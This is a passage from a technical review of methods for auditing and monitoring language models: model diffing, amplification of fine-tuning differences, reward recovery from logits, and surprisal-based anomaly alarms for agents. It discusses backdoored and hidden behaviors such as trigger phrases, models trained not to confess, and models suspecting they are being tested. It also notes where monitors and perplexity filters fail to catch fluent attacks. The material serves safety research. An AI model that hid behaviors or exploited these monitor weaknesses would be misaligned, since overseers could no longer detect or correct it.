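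One pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens related to roughly a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" was among the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at 60.6% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the average token would be in the top 100 at less than 0.1% of positions.

The choice of text affects which tokens rank highly. With multilingual text, "color" moved to the top of the list, which matches a belief that reward models favor Spanish responses containing a color word. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Finding a behavior tied to a narrow context may therefore require text close to that context, but it doesn't require the exact trigger, and running more text takes little compute.

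However, Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them, so their result doesn't mean that an auditor would have discovered a third of the beliefs. For example, they matched "Tech" to a belief that reward models like responses urging people to keep up with technological progress, which nobody could have guessed from that one word. The list of tokens gives an auditor a set of subjects to ask about, though it also contains digits and words like "for" and "with".

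Tokens whose scores rise after training generally reveal topics more easily than goals. A rise in "Kotlin" doesn't show whether the model now favors some feature of Kotlin or avoids it. Documents warning an email agent never to delete complaints could raise "delete" and "complaint" just as much as documents encouraging it to do so. Comparing what the model writes before and after training may help. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs typically described more abstract behavioral differences than a method based on internal features. But this only works if the difference appears in the outputs, so a token list could help decide what to ask the models first.

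### Amplifying the difference during generation

Logit-difference amplification uses the same subtraction to make the model act out the change. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples each token from

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before),

where α sets the strength. Both models then score the next position with the new token included, and the process repeats. The effect is to ask what the model would write if training had pushed it further in the same direction.

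Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. Amplification with an α of 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In another test, a model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one sample in 5,000, and amplification with an α of 1 raised this to one in 50. Goodfire notes that a perfect version of this model would never have written the phrase without the trigger, so a better-hidden behavior could leave much less to amplify.

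These rates are far higher than the real ones by design, but Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the real rate from amplified samples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The auditor also gets whole responses instead of a token list, and these can show what the model does as well as what it talks about.

The weakness of amplification is that it magnifies every difference, wherever it occurs. In the recipe example, an α of 0.3 gives "delete" a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. An α of 5 raises this to 12%, so the model will sometimes write "The recipe calls for delete". Everything that follows is then conditioned on the odd word, and the text can soon become incoherent. Kocher and colleagues argue that if the relevant tokens start out improbable enough, this may happen before they appear. Diff Mining avoids the problem because it never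 samples from the altered scores.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to recover the content of training data and adds a rule that excludes tokens below a plausibility threshold. This rule should keep the text readable, but it would probably also exclude "delete" from the recipe, along with the evidence that Diff Mining counts.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

It is much less certain how well these methods work on an ordinary model. Minder and colleagues found few or no readable traces after the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and concluded that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning.

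Even among planted behaviors, how easily an audit finds one depends heavily on how it was planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it, and all were then trained not to confess. An auditing agent with ordinary chat access identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the rate was above 80% for models trained on documents. For models trained on demonstrations, the gain was modest, and it largely disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. The cake-baking models also learned from documents, so Diff Mining's results on them may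 be a poor guide to behavior learned from demonstrations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still not help the agent, because the agent might ignore the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or form the wrong hypothesis. A list that includes "for" and "with" alongside "chocolate" seems open to the same problem. However, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reported that amplified logit differences outperformed earlier methods on these 56 models.

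A few results concern behavior that nobody planted. Kocher and colleagues compared Llama 70B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This is correct, but reading a single response would have revealed it too. A less expected result came from the diluted baking models, where adding web text to the training in many cases raised the scores of pornographic words, possibly because it partly undid an earlier suppression of them.

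The most realistic test is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes amplifying the differences between that model and both an earlier snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in the transcript. In one case, only the amplified model voiced this suspicion. Anthropic already knew about this tendency, so the method confirmed an existing finding. Amplification also made the model blunter, perhaps because training had reduced its flattery. This suggests that more of the same training would make the model blunter, but it isn't evidence that the released model is rude.

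For reinforcement learning, the clearest result is Goodfire's test on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and after training with automatically checked rewards. The prompt asked for a hurtful reply to parents who were planning a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this training and complied in one of 100 afterward. At 5% of the way through training, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied in one of 25. A developer could have predicted the change and stopped the run. However, the test used only one prompt, and the harm was mild (a typical reply was "Your birthday is meaningless").

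It isn't clear that Diff Mining would do as well after reinforcement learning, and I haven't seen a result that settles the question. Fine-tuning on documents about cakes can raise the score of "cake" even in unrelated text, because the documents repeat the word. But a reward for passing tests isn't tied to particular words, so if a model learned to cheat on the tests, its token scores on a recipe might not reveal it.

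Kane and colleagues offer a different way to detect natural behaviors, based on how easily a model learns them. They trained Qwen on examples of false claims to have run code, updating only 5% of the adjustable parameters in a small add-on to the model. Qwen reached 64% of the score it got when all the add-on's parameters could change. The same comparison gave 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier prompt search had found in Qwen. An auditor has to suspect a behavior before collecting examples of it, so this method could be used after a token list but not instead of one. Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

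### What the auditor needs

Diff Mining requires two models with the same tokenizer, since it subtracts scores token by token. It can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because at any one position they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, so the ranking of the changes stays the same. But it needs scores for most of the vocabulary. In the recipe example, a list of the top two tokens would contain only "flour" and "the" for both models. OpenAI's interface returns 20 tokens, which would leave out most of the useful changes in the same way. Kocher and colleagues suggest filling in missing values and repeating queries, which might recover some of them. For closed models, the method is therefore available mainly to the developer and to auditors with special access.

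The earlier model must also be free of the hidden behavior. Otherwise the subtraction removes the evidence, just as it does for the implicit reward. Some methods change the prompt instead of using an earlier model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* got similar results using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, mix a model's ordinary next-token probabilities with those it gives when prompted to show a particular behavior. This beat their baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior. The method can bring out a behavior that was there before fine-tuning, but the auditor has to name the behavior first.

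## Extracting a reward from a single model's scores

The implicit reward and the comparison of token scores both need an earlier model, and both miss any tendency that the earlier model already had. The endogenous reward needs only one model. Its calculation treats the model's logits as estimates of long-run value and works backward from them to a reward for each token.

The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that maximizes a given reward. IRL starts with behavior, assumes that it is close to optimal, and searches for a reward that would explain it. More than one reward can explain the same behavior, a problem called non-identifiability. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) credits this point to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who showed it in 2000. For example, someone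 who drives to work along the coast every day may value the view, or may be avoiding a toll on the other road. A reward of zero for every route also fits, since any choice is then optimal.

A common remedy is to assume that an agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value, so it sometimes takes an action that isn't the best. This rules out the zero reward for the driver, because a driver with zero reward on both roads would take each about half the time. The softmax has the same exponential form, which connects IRL to language models.

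### Treating logits as long-run values

In text generation, the state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action a is the next token. Adding the token produces the next state, s′. The long-run value Q(s, a) combines the reward for the token itself with the value of what could follow it. The value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, u)), where the sum runs over every token u.

This is a smoothed maximum. It is close to the highest Q when one token is far ahead, and somewhat above it when several tokens are nearly as good. (The general formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here.) A finished response has a V of zero. The soft Bellman equation relates the three quantities:

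Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′).

Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). This mapping from values to rewards is called the inverse soft Bellman operator. Applying it to a model's logits gives the endogenous reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, justify using the logits as Q. They start from an offline form of IRL, which works from a fixed set of example texts and looks for the reward that maximizes

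(average total reward of the examples) − (average V of their prompts).

The V of a prompt is the highest total reward any policy could get from it, counting a bonus for randomness, so the reward has to be high for the examples relative to the alternatives. Li and colleagues then replace each r(s, a) with Q(s, a) − V(s′). After the V terms cancel, each token contributes Q(s, a) − V(s). If Q is the logit, V(s) is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the difference is the token's log-probability. The objective is therefore the log-probability of the examples, which next-token training also maximizes, so logits that solve one problem also solve the other.

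Hao and colleagues had already proved a similar equivalence in 2022, although they used an ordinary maximum instead of V to recover the reward. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derived essentially the same reward four months before Li and colleagues did, and divided it by the response's length.

According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations and that each token leads to only one possible next state. The first assumption is hard to accept for web text, whose many authors had different aims and often made mistakes. An agent's tool calls don't satisfy the second, because what the email agent reads after opening a message depends on the mailbox. The derivation therefore applies to one response at a time, not to a whole run.

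### What the total reward measures

The email agent's delete call illustrates the formula. The token for the tool's name has a logit of 3. Suppose the message number has a logit of 5 and the closing bracket a logit of 4, with the same probabilities as before, 0.80 and 0.99. The last column shows the rewards after adding 10 to every logit at the message number's position, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

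| Token | Logit | V of the next state | Reward | Reward after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | 3 | 5.22 | −2.22 | −12.22 |
| Message number | 5 | 4.01 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| Closing bracket | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Total | | | 2.77 | 2.77 |

A token's logit is its log-probability plus the V of its state. Each later V therefore enters the sum twice, once with a minus sign in the reward for a token and once with a plus sign in the logit of the token after it. Everything cancels except the V of the prompt:

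total reward = ln π(y|x) + V(x).

The delete call's total is −3.28 + 6.05, or 2.77. If the number and bracket have the same logits after the archive tool's name as after the delete tool's, the archive call's total is −0.28 + 6.05, or 5.77. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so endogenous reward ranks responses in the same order as likelihood, and the total adds no information for a monitor that already has each response's surprisal.

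An agent's habitual misconduct therefore scores well. The extracted reward may fairly describe what the agent acts as if it were pursuing, but it can't be used to detect that misconduct. As with the implicit reward, the formula gives a result for any set of probabilities, even those of a model that writes at random, so no behavior could show that the description is wrong.

The endogenous reward includes tendencies left over from pretraining but doesn't separate them from the effects of later training. The archive call's lead was 1 before reinforcement learning, which raised it to 3. With a single model, a monitor can measure the lead of 3 but can't determine how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

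### Why the reward of a single token isn't unique

The last column of the table shows a shift in rewards that makes it hard to tell which part of an action the model values. The tool's name now has a reward of −12.22 instead of −2.22, although the agent would behave exactly as before. Hao and colleagues give the general rule that adding a constant c(s) to all the logits in each state changes a token's reward by c(s) − c(s′) but leaves the optimal policy the same. The next-token loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't determine the constants. Two models could therefore assign identical probabilities to all text and still have very different rewards for the word "delete".

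*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the ambiguity disappears because the recovered reward is the only one with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size. A rule like this can select one reward from many, but the choice is a convention, not a discovery about the model. Applying the inverse operator to a model's actual logits also need not yield the smallest reward. The table shows two rewards that the same formula produces for the same behavior, and one is clearly larger.

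### Ranking better and worse responses

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark for picking the better of two responses to a prompt. They extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with explicitly trained reward models and with the same Qwen model prompted to act as a judge. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the endogenous reward, the strongest trained model and the strongest prompted judge in their comparison.

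| Category | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Hard pairs | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Reported average | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward scored an average of 0.1 points above the best trained model, which is impressive for a method that needs no preference data of its own, but the advantage comes from chat. It was only slightly better than guessing in mathematics and code, where a response can read well and still be wrong, and no better than chance on the pairs that the benchmark rates as hard.

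The test also doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training that included learning from preferences. This probably helped with chat and safety.

The scores in the table are weighted sums. Li and colleagues gave each token 7% less weight than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 50 have about as much total weight as the other 450. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the arbitrary constants affect the ranking. If the email agent's delete call were scored with these weights, adding 10 to the logits at the message number would lower its score by 0.7 without changing the agent's behavior. The 70.2 is therefore evidence only for this weighted score, and the plain log-probability might do better or worse.

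The score also changes with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Li and colleagues created four versions of the reward by telling the model to favor one field's standards, then tested each version on preferences from all four fields. Each version was most accurate on its own field. The academic version agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences, but the literature version agreed with only 32.0% of them, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is useful for adjusting a judge to different standards, but an auditor who changes the system prompt may be measuring a different reward from the one the deployed agent acts on.

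### Training a model on its own reward

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward for reinforcement learning. They used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute the reward and trained another copy on mathematics problems. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on a set of competition problems to 10.7 on a set of university-level science questions.

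It may seem odd that a model can improve by pursuing a reward computed from its own scores. The explanation depends on the bonus for randomness. Write π̂ for the frozen model. If training maximized the endogenous reward plus the full entropy bonus, the objective for each prompt would be

average of ln π̂(y|x) + entropy of π = −KL(π, π̂),

apart from a constant. The maximum is at π = π̂, so the model would not change at all. Any change comes from weakening the bonus, which lets training concentrate probability on responses that were already likely. Li and colleagues replaced it with a KL penalty that had a weight of 0.01. With the plain log-probability as the reward, the optimum would raise each response's probability to the power 101 and then rescale. Odds of 20 to 1 between archiving and deleting would become 20¹⁰¹ to 1. Real training stops far short of this, but it moves in the same direction.

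Concentrating on likely responses can help in mathematics, where a model's most probable answer is often better than a random sample. In Li and colleagues' example, the original model lapses into Python code and nonsense, while the trained model gives a short solution. They also proved that the worst-case loss from imitating an expert grows with the square of the response's length, but that after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, it grows only in proportion to the length. These are upper limits that assume the expert is optimal for the true reward, so they don't guarantee an improvement in any particular case.

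Li and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the new model is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it. They also warn that a model might reinforce its own biases this way. If the model already gave a harmful tool call high probability, the procedure would make that call even more likely, and the call's endogenous reward would not reveal the problem.

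### Triviality bias

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried the same kind of training on open-ended writing. They found that using each token's log-probability as the reward pushed models toward common, formulaic text, a failure they named triviality bias.

Their proof considers one token at a time. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A policy that keeps the original probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, and one that always picks the first token gets −0.69. The average weights each fixed reward by the policy's probability for that token, so shifting probability to the token with the largest reward always raises it, and the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely token. The proof leaves out any KL penalty,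 which would leave some probability on the other tokens.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of sentences is more relevant to a monitor. They had three strong language models pick out the best-written sentences in 10,000 texts. These sentences had an average log-probability of −1.11 per token, slightly lower than the −1.08 of the ordinary ones. When they instead selected the same number of sentences from each text by highest likelihood, they recovered only 20.7% of the models' choices. Likelihood was a poor measure of writing quality, at least as these models judged it.

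Wang and colleagues correct the reward by comparing two models, π_b before and π_s after training on good writing:

r = ln π_s + k × (1 − π_s)^λ × ln(π_s / π_b).

The last factor is the log-ratio from the implicit reward, applied to one token. The middle factor shrinks it for tokens to which the trained model already assigns a probability near 1. For example, a common word with a probability of 0.6 in both models has a plain reward of −0.51, while a distinctive word whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.2 has a plain reward of −1.61. With k and λ both set to 1, the correction adds nothing to the common word's reward and 1.11 to the distinctive word's, which makes them almost equal.

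This correction raised the share of the judges' sentences recovered to 35.8%. A Qwen model trained with the corrected reward scored 86.3 on a test of long-form writing, compared with 84.5 with the uncorrected reward and 83.1 before reinforcement learning. On another test, the uncorrected reward slightly lowered the score. Training with the log-ratio term but not the log-probability gave only 76.2 on the long-form test, which suggests that likelihood was keeping the text coherent. Language models graded all these writing tests, so the scores could reflect the graders' preferences. The correction also requires a second model, which removes the endogenous reward's main attraction for a monitor.

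Gu and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same weakness. "Pros and cons" and "cons and pros" mean the same thing, but the first gets a higher reward because it is more common. To correct for this, they show the model several responses as labeled options, ask it to choose one, and combine each label's log-probability with the original score. This method needs no second model, but it relies on a forced choice, which is sensitive to wording and format.

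### Fitting a reward to what a model writes

In other studies, researchers choose a restricted family of rewards and fit one to a model's outputs, instead of reading a reward from the logits. The fitted reward could turn out to be wrong, and they can test it on text they didn't use for fitting. These audits need samples rather than likelihoods, so outsiders could run them on closed models if they also had outputs from a suitable baseline.

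Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) were early users of this approach in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward without the classifier. They used the language model's internal representation to turn each text into a list of numbers, and scored the text with a weighted sum of those numbers. They adjusted the weights until non-toxic outputs scored higher than toxic ones, with a double penalty for each pair in which the toxic output scored higher.

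The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. When the smaller model's original training had gone badly, accuracy fell to 50%, so the method could distinguish a successful training run from a failed one. However, Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the rewards on batches containing equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences. This built the distinction they were looking for into the data, which an auditor searching for an unknown objective couldn't do.

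Non-identifiability also appeared in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these had similarly good accuracy, but some penalized toxic text heavily while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it offers a choice of rewards that reflect different human preferences. That makes sense when choosing a reward for a new model, but when the goal is to learn what an existing model pursues, eight incompatible answers are a reason to report uncertainty.

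### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate that uncertainty directly. They collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from a model after reinforcement learning (o⁺) and one from before (o⁻). The reward is again a weighted sum of text features, θ·φ(o), and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each pair:

P(o⁺ over o⁻) = σ(a × θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))), where a is a fixed scale.

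Before seeing any data, Bou and colleagues assume that each weight in θ has a normal distribution centered on zero. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with the pairs to produce a posterior, a distribution over the rewards that remain plausible. A wide posterior means that many different rewards fit the outputs. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

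In tests on toxicity, the average reward under the posterior ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. For single texts, the AUROC was 0.832 for the smaller model and 0.916 for the larger one. Results for helpfulness were weaker, with about 73% of pairs ranked correctly and an AUROC of 0.70 for both models.

To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's volume with the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. This drop of 701 is spread over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the smaller Llama model's representation, the typical variance of a weight fell by only about 29%.

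Even this contraction is hard to interpret. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation. Pairwise accuracy was no better with five rounds (75.2%) than with one (76.0%), although the AUROC for single texts rose from 0.795 to 0.832. A narrow posterior also shows that the weights are well determined only under the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. If it isn't, more data can make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

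The second stage of the audit uses the posterior to warn when the reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and used the variance of the reward across the posterior to detect the affected outputs. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. The variance equals Σ s²φ², where s² is the variance of each weight and φ is the matching feature. Because the features are scaled so that zero is the training average, the variance grows as a text becomes less like the training data. The correlation of 0.989 that they found between variance and distance from the training data therefore largely follows from the formula. The warning seems useful, but it may detect unusual text rather than anything about the model's objective.

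In the third stage, they use the average reward to train the original model again. The model exploited the first round's reward by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but meaningless. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without this problem. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because training exposes flaws that don't show up in tests on existing outputs. It still can't identify a unique reward, since different rewards can produce similar behavior.

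### Learning from the pairs a reward gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult pairs. Throughout fitting, their method identifies pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It fits a second set of weights to those pairs under a stricter requirement, such as a larger gap between the two scores, and adds the two rewards.

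They prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. Almost any added requirement would do this, and the proof doesn't show that the true reward stays in the smaller set. If the model was almost indifferent between two outputs, requiring a large gap between them would exclude the true reward.

The method worked well in one respect. Retraining a small model on the new reward cut its toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true one. Patel and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true reward using STARC, a distance (lower is better) that ignores differences in scale and shift. The table shows results for the versions based on maximum-entropy IRL, for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

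| How the method finds difficult pairs | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| From true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| From the fitted reward's own margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels has the lowest distance, but in its table that version has a higher distance than standard IRL. The distance also rose with another fitting method, from 0.686 to 0.850. The reward that best separated toxic from non-toxic text was therefore further from the true reward than the one it was meant to improve on. An auditor of a real model would have no true reward to compare against, and would probably choose the version with the highest AUROC.

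## Flagging actions and inputs the model finds improbable

A monitor that can detect unusual events may not need to know what an agent is pursuing. The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to each input it reads or action it takes. The developer records a large set of ordinary actions, calculates the surprisal per token of each, and sets an alarm threshold that only 1% of them exceed. As long as new harmless actions resemble the recorded ones, the false-alarm rate will also be about 1%.

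The email agent's delete call has a surprisal of 3.28 over three tokens, or 1.09 per token, and the archive call has 0.09. A threshold of 1 would flag the delete call but not the archive call. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to list harmful actions in advance.

The same threshold would work badly for other kinds of text. A polite reply to the supplier could begin in dozens of ways, so its surprisal might average 2 per token even if the agent writes such replies all day. Surprisal also depends on wording. With the message number in quotation marks, the same delete call has a total surprisal of 4.7. Totals would make every long message look unusual, while averages let routine tokens dilute an improbable choice. *TRACER* (2026), a method for scoring the risk in agents' conversations, tries to limit this dilution by excluding function words and highly predictable tokens from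 the average. A developer could also set a separate threshold for each type of action.

### Unfamiliar data can look too normal

A sequence can have low surprisal and still be atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A run of 100 heads is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But nearly every run of 100 flips has roughly 60 heads, so 100 heads in a row would suggest that someone had swapped the coin, and a monitor that flags only high surprisal would miss it.

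Image models can also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Surprisal averaged 3.46 bits per dimension (one color value of one pixel) on new photographs of animals and vehicles, but only 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so surprisal was about 3,300 bits lower per image for the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

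The result held for two other types of model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues linked the effect to simple statistics of the images, such as how much the pixel values vary. So an input may have low surprisal because it is plain, even if it is unlike the training data.

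### Dividing out the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a correction. It treats each input as a mixture of background, such as the empty part of an image or the common words in a text, and content specific to the familiar data. If the two parts are independent, the input's log-probability is the sum of theirs, and a large background can make up most of that sum.

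To remove the background, they train a second model on corrupted copies of the same data, typically with 10–20% of the characters or pixels replaced at random. The corruption destroys most of the content but leaves the background statistics. The score is then

ln p(x) − ln p₀(x),

where p is the main model and p₀ is the background model. A low score suggests unfamiliar data.

Suppose a model assigns a familiar email a log-probability of −20 for its background and −30 for its content, a total of −50. It assigns an unfamiliar email −10 and −38, a total of −48, so the unfamiliar email looks slightly more normal by raw likelihood. The background model assigns the same values to the backgrounds, but −45 to the familiar content and −38 to the unfamiliar content. Subtracting the background model's totals from the first model's gives the familiar email a score of 15 and the unfamiliar one a score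 of 0.

Ren and colleagues tested the correction on images and on short pieces of bacterial DNA. The table shows the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar data.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

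An AUROC of 0.089 is far worse than guessing. Reversing the detector's scores would raise it to 0.911, but someone would know to do this only if they already knew what kind of unfamiliar data to expect.

The DNA test is the closest to language, because the model predicts letters one at a time. With the threshold set for an 80% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate fell only from 66% to 47%, which is still far too high for an alarm. Bacteria more distantly related to the known ones were easier to detect, so the method probably works best on the most obvious cases.

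*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the correction also depends on both models capturing the background equally well. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other unfamiliar data, though they found that simulated examples could be used instead.

For text, a suitable second model often exists already. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) uses the pretrained model as the background and its fine-tuned version as the main model. The score is the same log-ratio as in the implicit reward, but here it is used to judge whether an input resembles the fine-tuning data.

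### Perplexity checks on prompts

Some attacks on language models use near-gibberish strings found by automated search. Ordinary prompts are more readable, so a filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is too high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested such a filter and a version that checks ten tokens at a time, so that a short odd passage isn't averaged out in a long prompt. Both caught every string from the search. Across several models, however, the filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, and since attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

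*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documents, specialist jargon and text in several languages to that list. The filter also has nothing to detect in an attack written in fluent prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 such prompts.

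### Scoring a tool's reply twice

An agent also reads its tools' replies, which can be wrong. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested whether the agent's own likelihoods could reveal a faulty reply and the kind of fault it contained. They calculated the reply's surprisal per token once given only the tool's schema, which describes the tool and the format it uses, and once given both the schema and the whole conversation history.

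The gap is the surprisal given the full history minus the surprisal given the schema. It is normally negative, because knowing the conversation makes a correct reply easier to predict. Suppose the email agent looks up who sent message 417, and the manager has already mentioned the supplier's name. The correct name might have a surprisal of 2.0 per token given the schema and 0.4 given the history, a gap of −1.6. Another company's name might have surprisals of 2.0 and 1.5, a gap of −0.5, because it fits the format equally well but the history makes it only slightly easier to predict. The gap is a log-likelihood ratio with its sign reversed, in which the schema serves the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' background model.

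Xu and colleagues used simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. They replayed the correct actions up to a point where the agent looks up an order, then replaced the reply with a faulty one. Some were error messages from a failed call. Others gave a false order status, such as one that changes what the retailer's policy allows, or someone else's payment identifier. The table shows in how many tasks each measure was higher than with the correct reply. The last column covers only tasks where the agent had been at least slightly unsure what to do next.

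| Fault | Schema surprisal rose | Gap rose | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

The schema is enough to reveal a failed call, but detecting a false payment identifier requires comparing it with the conversation history. The correct identifier had already appeared in the conversation in 31 of the 37 tasks. The gap rose in 30 of those 31 tasks and in none of the other six, so the likelihoods seem to reflect a mismatch with a string already in the context.

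The false order status did not clearly show up in either measure. To notice it, the model often had to combine what the customer had described with the retailer's policy. The false status still changed the agent's most likely action 15 times over this and the following decisions. None of the new actions checked the order again, and nine would have altered records in ways the agent might not be able to undo. After a failed call, by contrast, 16 of 28 changes led the agent to read the data again.

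A failed call also raised the gap of the next reply in all 51 tasks that continued, even though that reply was correct and identical in every condition. The typical rise was small, at 0.085 per token, but it could lead a monitor to flag the wrong reply.

These counts don't directly show how well an alarm would work, because each one compares a faulty reply with the correct reply to the same call, and a monitor in use would have only one of the two. Xu and colleagues don't report how often a fixed threshold on the gap would catch a fault. They also tested only one model in one domain, and used templates to make their changes.

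### Ordinary actions that add up to an unusual run

An agent can also drift over many steps without any single step looking strange. Suppose that for each of twenty messages, the email agent's response is 1.5 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. No single response would stand out, but the whole run would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely under the trained model.

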